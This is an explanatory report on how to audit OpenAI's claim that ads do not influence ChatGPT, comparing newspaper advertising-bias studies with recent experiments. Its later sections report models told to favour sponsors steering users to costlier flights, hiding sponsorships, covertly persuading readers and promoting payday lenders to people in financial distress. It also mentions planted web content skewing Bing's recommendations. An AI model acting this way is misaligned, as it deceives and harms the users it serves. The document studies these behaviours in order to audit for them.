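Advertising and coverage can rise together even if neither affects the other, because a third factor, such as quality, size or fame, affects both. Statisticians call this confounding. Coverage can also affect advertising, as Reuter and Zitzewitz found when companies tended to advertise more in a magazine after it had praised them. And because advertising pays for journalism in general, coverage of a company could rise or fall with advertising even if no outlet was favouring it. Hu (2024) found in *Financial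 News Production* that swings in advertising revenue change the amount and quality of financial news that outlets produce.

Anyone who noticed that ChatGPT recommended advertisers more often than other companies would face the same problem, because the advertisers might just be better known or have better products.

### Controlling for quality

Reuter and Zitzewitz chose mutual funds because an outsider can measure most of what should matter to an editor. They analysed mentions of funds in three personal finance magazines and two national newspapers from January 1997 to December 2002. They used regression, which estimates how one factor relates to another while holding others constant. The factors held constant included each fund's past returns, costs, size and independent rating.

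They also controlled for how much each company advertised overall. This mattered because even Consumer Reports, which accepts no advertising, tended to recommend funds from companies that advertised more than average. Heavy advertisers probably had something that honest reviewers liked. They therefore tested whether companies received extra praise in the particular magazines where they advertised.

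In all three magazines, funds were more likely to make the list if their company had advertised more. In Money, an extra $1 million of advertising by a company was associated with an increase of 0.2 percentage points in each of its funds' chances of making the list, compared with a typical fund's chance of 0.5 per cent. Reuter and Zitzewitz also used their model to predict each publication's choices with and without the effect of advertising.

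| Publication | Fund companies' share of advertising revenue | Predicted recommendations that change without the advertising effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | 23% |
| SmartMoney | 16% | 22% |
| Money | 15% | 8.5% |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | No effect found |
| New York Times | 1.1% | No effect found |

The study found no sign of advertiser influence in the two newspapers, but this result deserves some caution. The Journal column mostly reported industry news and rarely recommended anything, so advertisers had less to influence. The Times column profiled only about 200 funds in seven years, a small sample.

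The magazine results held up against several other explanations. Advertisers got more praise but not more criticism, as they should have if readers simply wanted to hear about companies whose ads they had seen. Allowing for funds' later returns barely changed the results, which suggests that editors weren't choosing advertisers' funds for some quality that the controls missed. Companies that started advertising in Money in the six months before the list came out were also more likely to appear on it. This evidence is fairly convincing but, as Reuter and Zitzewitz acknowledge, not conclusive, because the companies still chose where to advertise.

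Advertisers could have influenced coverage without anyone ordering it. A former reporter at one of the magazines told the researchers that reporters commonly screened funds in a database, then chose among the eligible ones partly by whether they had senior contacts at the fund companies to quote. When large advertisers visited the magazine's offices, they made a point of meeting reporters.

Readers who followed the recommendations lost little, because the advertisers' funds performed about as well as the ones they displaced. But the companies gained a good deal, as a positive mention in one of the magazines was associated with a 7 to 8 per cent increase in a fund's size over the next year. An auditor who checked only how well the recommended funds performed would therefore have missed the bias.

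### Following the same newspaper over time

Researchers can also deal with confounding by comparing a newspaper with itself. They give each newspaper its own baseline in the regression, called a fixed effect, and look only at departures from that baseline. This removes the effect of anything permanent about the paper, such as its politics or readership.

In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) studied coverage in Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. The advertiser was the national government, which could place its ads more or less where it liked. A research assistant measured how much of each front page went to corruption scandals involving the administration then in office, which produced 466 monthly observations covering 101 scandals.

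A paper that got an extra 260,000 pesos of government advertising in a month (one standard deviation) gave these scandals 0.23 of a front page less coverage, a difference of 18 per cent of a standard deviation. Coverage of scandals involving the police, the church and trade unions showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that advertising was just crowding out scandals in general.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the controls. With a baseline for each newspaper and each month, an extra million pesos of advertising was associated with about two fewer front pages. Adding a separate baseline for each pairing of newspaper and president cut this to 0.87, because presidents gave more ads to papers that agreed with them and would have covered them more gently anyway. Allowing each pairing its own trend over time cut it to 0.53, which was only marginally significant. The main estimate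 also shrank between versions of the paper, from 37 per cent of a standard deviation in the 2009 version, as quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Markets in Everything* (2009), to 25 per cent in a later working version.

Di Tella and Franceschelli do not claim to have shown causation. For example, a government might simply dislike seeing its ads next to corruption stories. The study also covered only four newspapers, so a single one can greatly affect the results. The relationship was by far the strongest at Ámbito Financiero, a small financial daily.

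*Analyzing Patterns and Influence of Advertising in Print Newspapers* (Vardhan, Kumaraguru and Garimella, 2025) applied the same idea to companies, using image recognition to find the ads and articles in 12,358 editions of five Indian newspapers from 2018 to 2024. Companies got more articles, and more favourable ones, when they advertised more. Giving each pairing of company and newspaper its own baseline halved the relationship between advertising and the number of articles, much as a similar step had done in Argentina. The relationship with tone became statistically insignificant once the researchers allowed for how often people searched for the company on Google and gave each company a baseline. The abstract's claim that the findings are robust to popularity holds only for the amount of coverage. Extra articles are still weak evidence of favouritism, because a company that launches a phone,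 for example, will buy ads and make news in the same month.

### Using outside events

Baselines cannot separate the effect of advertising from the effects of other things that change at the same time. To separate them, researchers look for an event that neither the newspaper nor the advertiser arranged for the purpose.

Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, studied newspaper coverage of car safety recalls in the United States between 2000 and 2014. Recalls are a useful test of advertisers' influence because manufacturers want less coverage of them and readers want more. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Differences in reader interest, the most obvious innocent explanation, would predict more coverage of these recalls, because a manufacturer that advertises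 heavily in a paper probably sells a lot of cars to its readers.

Researchers who study recalls know what there was to report, but ads are not randomly assigned to newspapers. A paper in a town with a car plant might carry more of the company's ads and also go easy on the company to protect local jobs. Researchers still need baselines or other controls to rule out such explanations.

*Negative Shocks and Advertising Strategy* examines newspaper coverage of corporate misconduct in China. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in coverage of heavier advertisers with the change for lighter ones. Newspapers covered the misconduct of heavier advertisers less, though competition between papers reduced the effect.

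Gurun and Butler (2012), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, used an event that changed a newspaper's need for money. They studied eight American city papers, the Wall Street Journal and a newswire from 2002 to 2006, and measured the share of words in each story's opening that a financial dictionary classes as negative. After allowing for differences between companies and between papers, they found that city papers used fewer negative words about companies based within 100 miles. Advertising seemed to be one reason, since companies that advertised in local papers got coverage 13.2 per cent more positive, by this measure, than similar companies that did not.

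In October 2003, the classified-ads website Craigslist entered Pittsburgh and St. Louis and began competing with the local papers. Gurun and Butler expected the papers to become more eager to please their corporate advertisers. The link between advertising and kind wording did get stronger afterwards, especially for companies based nearby. This is good evidence because Craigslist had no interest in how the papers wrote about those companies. But it involves only two newspapers, and other things about them may have changed in the same years.

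The study's biggest weakness is that its advertising records show a company's total spending on local newspapers but not which newspapers it advertised in. A company could have spent its whole budget in Denver and still counted as a local advertiser when the Boston Globe wrote about it.

### Where the bias appeared

Newspapers favored advertisers by running fewer articles about a recall or giving a scandal less of the front page, and seldom by printing anything false. Gurun and Butler give an example from 2004, when May Department Stores, a St. Louis company, agreed to buy the Marshall Field's chain. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch opened its story with the chief executive calling it "a banner day". The Wall Street Journal reported that the price was well above the highest analyst prediction, which the Post-Dispatch's opening left out. Both accounts were accurate, and someone who read only one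 would have had no reason to suspect a slant.

Newspapers also tended to omit news where doing so was least likely to hurt sales. When the Argentine papers were getting more government money, they gave scandals less space but did not reliably report them later. Di Tella and Franceschelli found that sales of the two largest papers fell when they were slow to report a scandal, which may explain why more government money did not reliably delay coverage. In China, the effect was stronger for misconduct outside the paper's own area, which local readers presumably cared less about.

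Official rules were a poor guide to which publications would show a bias. In 1996, editors at several personal finance magazines, including all three that Reuter and Zitzewitz later studied, said in Kiplinger's that advertisers had no influence on content. The national newspapers said much the same, but the study's results supported the claim only for the newspapers. Dependence on the advertisers in question fits the results better, and it can vary widely. *A Friendly Turn*, a study of advertising bias in the news, gives the example of General Motors, which supplied 18.65 per cent of one newspaper's revenue and 2.5 per cent of another's.

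ChatGPT has so many advertisers that few of them can have that sort of influence over OpenAI. This is some reassurance that its answers won't favour a particular company, but less that they won't favour advertisers in general or encourage people to buy things.

These methods all compare those who paid more with those who paid less, so a bias that didn't vary with payment would be very hard to find. Di Tella and Franceschelli point out that if all four newspapers had been equally biased, their tests would have found nothing. Reuter and Zitzewitz had a similar difficulty with magazines that emphasised funds' past returns over low costs. Simply choosing the cheapest funds would have served readers of Kiplinger's and SmartMoney better. The magazines' emphasis may have suited advertisers with expensive funds, but the study treated it as a legitimate editorial opinion.

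### Who knew what advertisers had paid

All of these studies needed advertising records that did not rely on what the newsrooms said. Reuter and Zitzewitz bought theirs from a company that measured the ads in each publication and estimated their cost from quoted rates. For the two newspapers, its estimates of total advertising revenue were often within 10 per cent of the figures in their owners' accounts. In Argentina, an anti-corruption group, Poder Ciudadano, got the government's spending records through a formal request. (Di Tella sat on its board for part of the period.) The records began in 2000, so for the two earlier years the researchers measured the government's ads in the newspapers on two random days a month. Vardhan and colleagues had no spending records, so they used each ad's size and position together with the papers' rates.

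Researchers can measure advertising from a publication's pages because everyone who buys an edition sees the same ads, but ChatGPT's ads vary between conversations. Volunteers could save the ads they see, which would show who advertises and very roughly how often, but not what each advertiser paid.

OpenAI must have full records of each advertiser's spending, since it bills them. It has published only totals, but a study of this kind needs spending by advertiser and by month. If an assistant earned commission on sales, researchers would also need the rate each shop paid. An outside researcher given these records should check a sample against the advertisers' own invoices, to guard against the kind of falsification that fooled the circulation auditors.

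AI assistants' answers are also harder to collect than newspaper articles, because they are private and no library keeps them. But a researcher can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times, which isn't possible with an editor.

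## Turning the promise into claims that can be tested

OpenAI's promise that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" is hard to audit because "ads", "influence" and "answers" can each mean several things. Even a researcher with every record OpenAI holds, including what each advertiser spent, would still have to decide what to look for.

"Ads" could mean the ad under an answer, the companies that buy ads, or the fact that OpenAI sells them at all. "Influence" implies a comparison with the answer ChatGPT would otherwise have given, and OpenAI has never described that answer. In January, OpenAI also wrote that responses are driven by "what's objectively useful", which is a different standard, because an assistant could ignore advertising and still give bad advice.

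"Answers" was the clearest of the three until September, when OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking an ad. In November OpenAI added Business Agents, chat assistants that companies build and publish inside ChatGPT, and a company can pay to promote its agent through ChatGPT's ads, according to Rijo (2026), in *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub*. OpenAI presumably doesn't count what these agents write as ChatGPT's answers, but auditors would have to settle that before they began.

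### Four claims

An auditor could split the promise into four claims, each broader than the one before:

1. Showing a given ad does not change the answer it appears with.
2. ChatGPT does not treat a given company more favourably because it buys ads.
3. ChatGPT's answers are the same as they would be if OpenAI sold no ads.
4. No source of revenue changes the answers, whether it is ads, subscriptions, commissions or sales of OpenAI's own products.

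OpenAI could keep the narrowest claim, the one about a given ad, and still break all the others. Free users can turn ads off in return for lower usage limits, and OpenAI says this does not change how ChatGPT answers. Anyone with two accounts could check by turning ads off in one and comparing the answers. But if both accounts use the same model and it has learned to favour regular advertisers, it will favour them whether or not an ad appears. Matching answers would therefore support only the claim about a given ad.

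### Measuring influence against a baseline

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

Here *x* is a product, *u* is the user's preferences and *c* is the context, such as the question. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends the product when someone makes a commercial intervention, π, and the second is the probability without one. The "do" means that someone actually makes the change while everything else stays the same, which rules out the confounding that affected the newspaper studies.

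Take an invented mattress company, Northbed, that advertises on ChatGPT. When users ask for a mattress under $800, ChatGPT recommends Northbed 30 per cent of the time. Whether that reflects any influence depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Chance of recommending Northbed | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same conversation, without Northbed's ad | 30% | 0 points |
| Northbed had never advertised on ChatGPT | 27% | 3 points |
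| OpenAI sold no ads | 24% | 6 points |
| OpenAI earned the same whatever users bought | 20% | 10 points |

With these numbers, OpenAI could truthfully say that the ad had no effect, even though commercial interests had raised Northbed's chances by half. Nobody could tell which answers were slanted, because most users who were told to buy a Northbed would have been told the same anyway.

The same subtraction works for outcomes other than a product. An auditor could measure how often ChatGPT tells people that their old mattress is fine. If that rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent, every mattress company might gain equally, and the newspaper studies could have missed that kind of bias.

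The last two baselines in the table are hard to observe. An OpenAI that had never sold ads would have had less money and might have trained a different model for reasons unrelated to promoting advertisers' products. An auditor needs a baseline that somebody can produce, such as a second model trained without any advertising data. Where nobody can produce one, the company has to replace its broader claims with claims about its conduct, such as "we do not use ad revenue to choose between models", which an auditor can check against records.

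### From product mentions to preferences

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers, and the baseline gets harder to define at each one.

Product mentions are the simplest. The assistant either names Northbed or doesn't, so an auditor can count mentions with and without the intervention.

Framing changes which kind of solution the answer emphasises. One of Qiu and Mei's examples is an assistant that tells people to invest in a good treadmill because a dominant treadmill manufacturer has paid for that advice. Suppose the assistant used to suggest a treadmill in 20 per cent of answers about getting fit, and named this manufacturer in half of those. If it now suggests treadmills in 30 per cent of answers, the share of answers naming the manufacturer rises from 10 to 15 per cent, even though the manufacturer's share of treadmill recommendations hasn't changed. An auditor can't attribute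 that rise to the payment without knowing how often a neutral assistant would suggest treadmills. Models have biases that nobody paid for, and their answers also vary with chance and with the wording of the question. The personal finance magazines that emphasised past returns over low costs posed the same problem.

At the third tier, the assistant redirects behaviour by suggesting a link or a follow-up question or, if it is an agent, by choosing which service to use. An agent that searches only Expedia excludes every hotel listed only on Booking.com, and the user may never know. Everything the agent says about the hotels it found could still be accurate and balanced. The baseline is what the user would have done next without the suggestion, and that doesn't appear in the conversation.

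Preferences are the last tier. An assistant might mention the same brands for months, or store them in its memory of a user, until the user comes to like them. The baseline is what the same person would have preferred after months with a different assistant. An auditor could approximate it by randomly assigning volunteers to different assistants and following them for a long time, though television ads and friends would also influence them during that time. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of any company doing this for money. They offer the tiers as a vocabulary and do not prove that anyone can measure all four.

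### Routes that act while ChatGPT is answering

Ads could influence an answer most directly by appearing in the model's context, the text it receives before replying. A log of that text would show whether an ad was there, but only OpenAI's staff, or an auditor they let in, could read it. OpenAI runs ad selection separately so that a slow or failed ad service does not delay replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). ChatGPT therefore can't be waiting for the winning ad before it answers. The ad could still enter the context of the next reply, so an auditor should check whole conversations.

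An instruction to favour advertisers could also be in the system prompt. The engineers who maintain the prompt would see it, and the change history should record who added it and when. Outsiders sometimes get an assistant to recite its system prompt, but they can't be sure the recitation is accurate or complete.

Retrieval is harder to inspect. A search system scores documents for relevance and passes the highest-scoring ones to the model. Qiu and Mei describe how an operator could add a second score that depends on an advertiser's bid. The model might then summarise the chosen pages accurately, and the reply would look free of advertising. The added score would be visible in the ranking code and the stored scores, but outside auditors usually can't see either.

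Since 10 November, businesses have also been able to supply information directly, by claiming a profile through OpenAI's Business Hub and uploading product feeds with prices and stock levels, which ChatGPT may use in its answers. On its sign-up page, *Businesses in ChatGPT*, OpenAI invites them to "understand and shape how you show up", although its help page says advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" responses. Both statements could be true, because a business doesn't have to advertise to upload a feed. But Rijo reports that existing advertisers can claim their profiles through their OpenAI representative. If this leaves them with fuller profiles, and ChatGPT's answers favour products it has good information about, advertisers would gain an unintended advantage.

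OpenAI has the upload records for these feeds. Each business can see how often ChatGPT mentions it, but not the prompts behind the mentions. A business could compare its count before and after it began advertising, but it couldn't tell whether any difference came from a change in ChatGPT or from users asking different questions.

OpenAI's claim about checkout commissions, for example, needs tighter wording. When OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), it said that merchants' fees did not influence product results and that Instant Checkout items were "not preferred". The next sentence listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" as a factor in ranking merchants that sell the same product. The feature may therefore have affected which shop ChatGPT suggested for buying a running shoe, but not which shoe it suggested. A shop that had declined to pay the fee would reasonably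 call that influence.

Commissions leave a clear record. From late January 2026, OpenAI deducted 4 per cent of each sale by merchants using the e-commerce platform Shopify, according to eCommerceNews, so OpenAI had the full ledger and each merchant could see its own payments. To find out whether those payments affected the order of the shops, an auditor would also need the ranking code. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports that OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) explains that OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet for now. Wallet is starting with subscribers to the Pro plan, so a later fee would bring a commercial incentive to a plan that has no ads.

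Agents can also pick up ads from the outside tools they use. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for ads in tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. In November they found evidence of advertising at 579 of 101,363 openly accessible server addresses, or 0.57 per cent. Only 9.3 per cent of the 6,499 ads they examined were explicitly labelled as sponsored, so a model would often have little sign that a result was an ad. On about half of the servers that returned ads, the operators had inserted the ads themselves, and the AI company may earn nothing from them.

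Outsiders can observe this route more easily than most others, because they can call public tools and read the results. The researchers could not check another 159,724 addresses, which required credentials. An agent's own log should also contain each tool's results. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools attach a standard note to every ad, naming the advertiser and the reason for showing the ad. An app could display this note regardless of what the model wrote.

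### Routes that act before anyone asks a question

Post-training on ratings and engagement data can introduce commercial influence if the recorded actions include purchases. Training staff could see which signals the reward model uses, and the datasets and training code would record them. Removing ad clicks might not be enough, because longer conversations and return visits could be partial proxies for clicks.

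The choice of training data could have a similar effect. Someone might filter out examples in which the assistant talks a user out of buying something, because they seem unhelpful. The filtering code and dataset inventories would show which examples were removed, though perhaps not why. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users cannot audit favouritism between products without access to training data or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). They probably do need that access to find the cause of a bias, but outsiders can sometimes detect the bias from the answers alone.

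Ad revenue could influence a model's answers through launch decisions, even if training used no commercial data. A company might train several models this way, try each on a small share of users, and release the one that earned the most. Executives and product analysts would know about this, and the trial results and launch reviews would record it. Finding ad revenue in a launch review would not prove that it determined which model was released, but an auditor would want to know why it was included.

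Finally, staff may do what they expect to be profitable without being told to. The Chicago Sun-Times editors who apparently cut Neiman Marcus from a story needed no order, and an engineer who knows that a quirk of the model is profitable may leave it unfixed. Colleagues might notice, and bonus criteria, performance reviews and internal messages may contain some evidence, but there may be no record at all.

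### Payment, self-preference and gaming

A slanted recommendation doesn't show who caused it. An advertiser may have paid the platform, the platform may be favouring its own products, or an outsider may have manipulated the model without the platform's help. Qiu and Mei point out that these causes can produce similar answers but call for different remedies: disclosure for paid influence, antitrust enforcement for self-preference, and better security against manipulation.

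Outsiders already manipulate assistants' answers as a business. In generative engine optimisation, companies write web pages to suit the assistants that will retrieve them. Qiu and Mei cite one experiment in which adding citations, quotations and statistics made a source up to about 40 per cent more visible in answers. In another, doctored web content made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. *Position* (2026) argues that companies hiding promotion in reviews and forums can outperform those that advertise openly, which pushes others to hide their promotion too.

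This affects assistants without ads too. Anthropic has promised that advertisers will not influence the responses of its assistant, Claude. If that promise is read literally, Anthropic would break it whenever a company that advertises anywhere fooled Claude with a planted review. Anthropic presumably means advertisers who pay it, and a testable claim would include that limit.

An auditor can partly separate these causes by repeating the question with search turned off, or with the suspect pages removed. If the slant disappears, it came from the retrieved pages, and the auditor should be able to tell from the ranking code whether the platform boosted them. Gaming becomes paid influence if the platform polices it less strictly when its own advertisers do it.

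### The claims in testable form

Each row of this table pairs a claim with one route OpenAI could take to break it. Self-preference falls under the claim about revenue of any kind and could happen through almost any of the routes.

| Claim | Route | Evidence needed | Access needed | Breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A given ad does not change the answer | Ad text in context | The model's full input; answers with ads on and off | Input logs; ordinary accounts for the comparison | Ad text that the user did not share, or a difference above the threshold |
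| Buying ads does not earn a company better treatment | System prompt | Every version of the prompt | Change history | An instruction to favour advertisers |
| Buying ads does not earn a company better treatment | Retrieval and product feeds | Ranking factors; recommendations before and after companies start advertising | Ranking code; spending by advertiser | A ranking factor based on ad spending, or a gain above the threshold |
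| Selling ads does not change answers | Ratings, engagement and choice of data | Signals in the reward; reasons for filtering data | Training records | Ad clicks or ad-driven sales used to score answers or select data |
| Selling ads does not change answers | Launch decisions | Trial results; launch reviews | Internal documents | Ad revenue counted in a model's favour |
| No revenue changes answers | Checkout commissions | Fees and rankings by merchant | Payment records; ranking code | A higher rank for merchants that pay |
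| No revenue changes answers | Tools that return ads | Tool results; payments from tool operators | Agent logs; contracts | A preference for tools that pay the AI company |
| No revenue changes answers | Staff anticipating what pays | Bonus criteria; interviews | Personnel records; staff | Rewards for revenue given to staff who shape answers |

### How much influence is too much

Auditors can identify many of these breaches without measuring their effects. If they find ad spending in the ranking code, they don't have to work out how much it changed the results. Claims about effects do require measurement, and no measurement can prove that an influence is exactly zero. ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so two batches of answers will differ slightly even when the commercial conditions are the same.

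The company therefore has to state a threshold. It might claim that across 500 published shopping questions, becoming an advertiser raises a company's chance of being recommended by less than one percentage point. A test would support this claim only if the whole plausible range for the increase fell below one point. A range from minus one to plus two points would be inconclusive, even though it includes zero. Without this rule, a company could pass by running a test too small to detect an effect.

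ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a hundred asked for a product recommendation each week, even an effect of one point would change 120,000 recommendations a week. The threshold should depend on the subject, because an effect of that size might be tolerable for mattresses but unacceptable for loans or medicines. It should also limit the effect on individual questions, because a gain of 50 points on ten of the 500 questions, with none on the rest, would average out to one point.

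A company could also treat the threshold as an allowance and sell any amount of influence below it. To prevent that, the rules on conduct should make deliberately favouring an advertiser a breach, however small the effect. The threshold would then apply only to influence that nobody intended or that the records don't reveal. The company also shouldn't set the threshold alone, or after seeing the results.

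## How models behave when they are told to favour a sponsor

To test for commercial influence, an auditor has to know what it looks like in an answer. Several research groups have produced it deliberately by telling a model to favour a sponsor, usually in the system prompt, and measuring how its answers change. Because the researchers chose the sponsor and wrote the instruction, they know which answers the model gave under that instruction.

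These experiments show what models would probably do if a company told them to favour a sponsor, and which features of their answers would reveal it. They are not evidence that ChatGPT or any other deployed assistant favours its advertisers, because the instruction came from the experimenters. OpenAI says it gives its models no such instruction, and only access to its systems or studies of the live product could show otherwise.

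### A choice between two flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They defined seven kinds of conflict between a user and a company, including recommending a more expensive product, hiding a flaw and promoting a harmful service, and built experiments around them.

In the main experiment, the model worked as a booking assistant for a travel site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The researchers used the system prompt to tell it to prioritise those airlines. It then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost about half as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

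The prompt encouraged the model to favour sponsors but did not require it, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying. Even so, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive one more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent.

Models were harder on users who seemed rich. When details such as the user's occupation suggested wealth, they recommended the sponsored flight 64.1 per cent of the time on average, against 48.6 per cent for users who seemed poor. To separate the reasons, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

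$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

Here *c<sub>s</sub>* and *c<sub>n</sub>* are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The function σ turns the total into a probability. α is the model's general leaning towards sponsors, β measures its response to the user's extra cost, and γ measures its response to the company's commission. Most models responded to the user's cost, but they responded much less consistently to the commission.

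An auditor who always posed as a student on a tight budget would therefore tend to underestimate the influence. If models treat a sponsor paying 1 per cent much like one paying 20 per cent, the methods used in the newspaper studies would tend to miss this kind of bias.

The researchers also told models to act only in the customer's interest, which worked at least partly on many of them. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini then recommended the sponsored flight more often in nearly every case, sometimes more than 90 per cent of the time. An auditor who found "put the customer first" in a system prompt would therefore still have to test how the model behaves.

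### Influence without lies

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Grok also described the sponsored flight more favourably about 95 per cent of the time. Since the sponsors were chosen at random and their flights cost more, an honest assistant should have done so at most half the time.

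Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in any of these answers, so a fact-checker would have passed them all. The models misled users by leaving things out. When they mentioned the sponsored flight, they concealed the price in an average of 21 per cent of answers and the sponsorship in 65 per cent. Claude 4.5 Opus never concealed the price or described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

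A third set of tests involved services instead of flights. Every model solved a maths problem when asked for help, but most also promoted a sponsored study service that the user no longer needed. The GPT models did not, but this was a poor guide to how they behaved when a user in financial trouble asked for advice. GPT-5.1 promoted a sponsored payday lender in 71 per cent of those answers. All the other models recommended the lenders at least 60 per cent of the time, except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so at most 1 per cent of the time. In both tests, the models were instructed to promote the sponsor only when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

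Some of the figures for individual models may be unreliable. The paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer users as 27 per cent in one place and zero in another. The researchers steered the models only through prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how models would behave if they had learned to favour a sponsor in training. Companies have since replaced most of these models.

### The replication and the comparison table

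In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They reproduced the main result. The open-weight models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials, and the OpenAI models in 53 per cent. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer users, although the difference was statistically significant in only three.

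The researchers then added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0 per cent for the open models and to zero for OpenAI's.

The paper's title slightly overstates the table's effect, because the request also included an instruction to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without any table, cut the open models' rate to 2.4 per cent. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser left the rate at 20.1 per cent. Users can apparently overcome a mild sponsorship instruction by stating exactly how the model should choose, which is easier for flights than for mattresses or pensions.

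The result also suggests that auditors can weaken the influence they are looking for by how they word their questions. Asking for tables sorted by price, for example, makes answers easy to score but may remove most of that influence.

The exception was payday loans. The open models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues did not test the comparison request here. They argue that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare lenders, and that only safety training would help. They counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply warning against payday loans would also count as a promotion. They checked 30 replies from this test and the study-service one, and put the overcount below 2 per cent. But even if all 30 had been counted correctly, the error rate could be nearly 10 per cent.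 The true rate of promotion is still probably very high.

The replication also showed that the measurement can easily go wrong. Both teams used another model as a judge to classify answers. In one early run, the judge used its whole output limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the measured sponsored rate was 4.7 per cent instead of about 65. Even after the errors were fixed, three judges put the rate for the same 1,000 replies at 47, 65 and 71 per cent. They disagreed more about whether an answer had concealed a sponsorship. An auditor should therefore keep every answer, publish the judge's instructions and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

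### How readers responded to persuasion

A slanted recommendation matters more if people follow it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and methods in advance. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five recent models.

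A fifth of the books on offer, again chosen at random, were "sponsored". Random selection avoids the confounding that affected the newspaper studies. If promotion had no effect, people would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
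| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect on what people chose, and the difference between search and chat could have been due to chance. People chose sponsored books more than twice as often when the model was told to persuade them. The labels and the warning helped people notice the promotion but made no statistically significant difference to their choices. All five models had similar effects.

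Salvi and colleagues also compared how the models described sponsored and other books within the same conversation. When told to persuade, models wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. They used superlatives and emotional praise far more often for sponsored books and were more likely to explain why the book suited that particular reader, but they rarely made things up outright.

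Models hedged about unsponsored books, with caveats and warnings, 55 percentage points more often than about sponsored ones, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did more of either. The models adapted to each reader, so this doesn't prove that the hedging changed anyone's mind, but it is a good reason to examine what an assistant writes about companies that don't advertise.

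When the researchers told models to hide the persuasion, some of these signs shrank much more than others. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8 and the gap in length from 67 words to 29, but the gap in hedging fell only from 55 points to 38. An auditor who relied on one measure could therefore pick one that a careful company had already suppressed. When models merely listed sponsored books first, they described them in almost the same language as the other books, so only the order would show the influence.

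Books are cheap and the study covered a single shopping session, so the effect on larger purchases could be quite different. A real advertiser might also do better than these random sponsors by promoting books only to readers likely to want them.

### What people noticed

Only 22.3 per cent of participants reported any bias when the model openly tried to persuade them, and 14.6 per cent when it did so covertly. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the model had promoted. Persuaded participants seemed about as happy with their choices as everyone else, and they kept their book at similar rates when offered a dollar instead. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. The seller would therefore have learned very little from complaints and satisfaction scores.

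In an earlier experiment, Tang, Sun and colleagues (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024) asked 179 people to use a chatbot for tasks such as writing a cover letter or planning meals. Some saw replies without ads, some saw replies with ads written into the text, and some saw the same kind of ad-containing replies with a "Sponsored" link in the corner. About half of the people shown the link didn't notice it.

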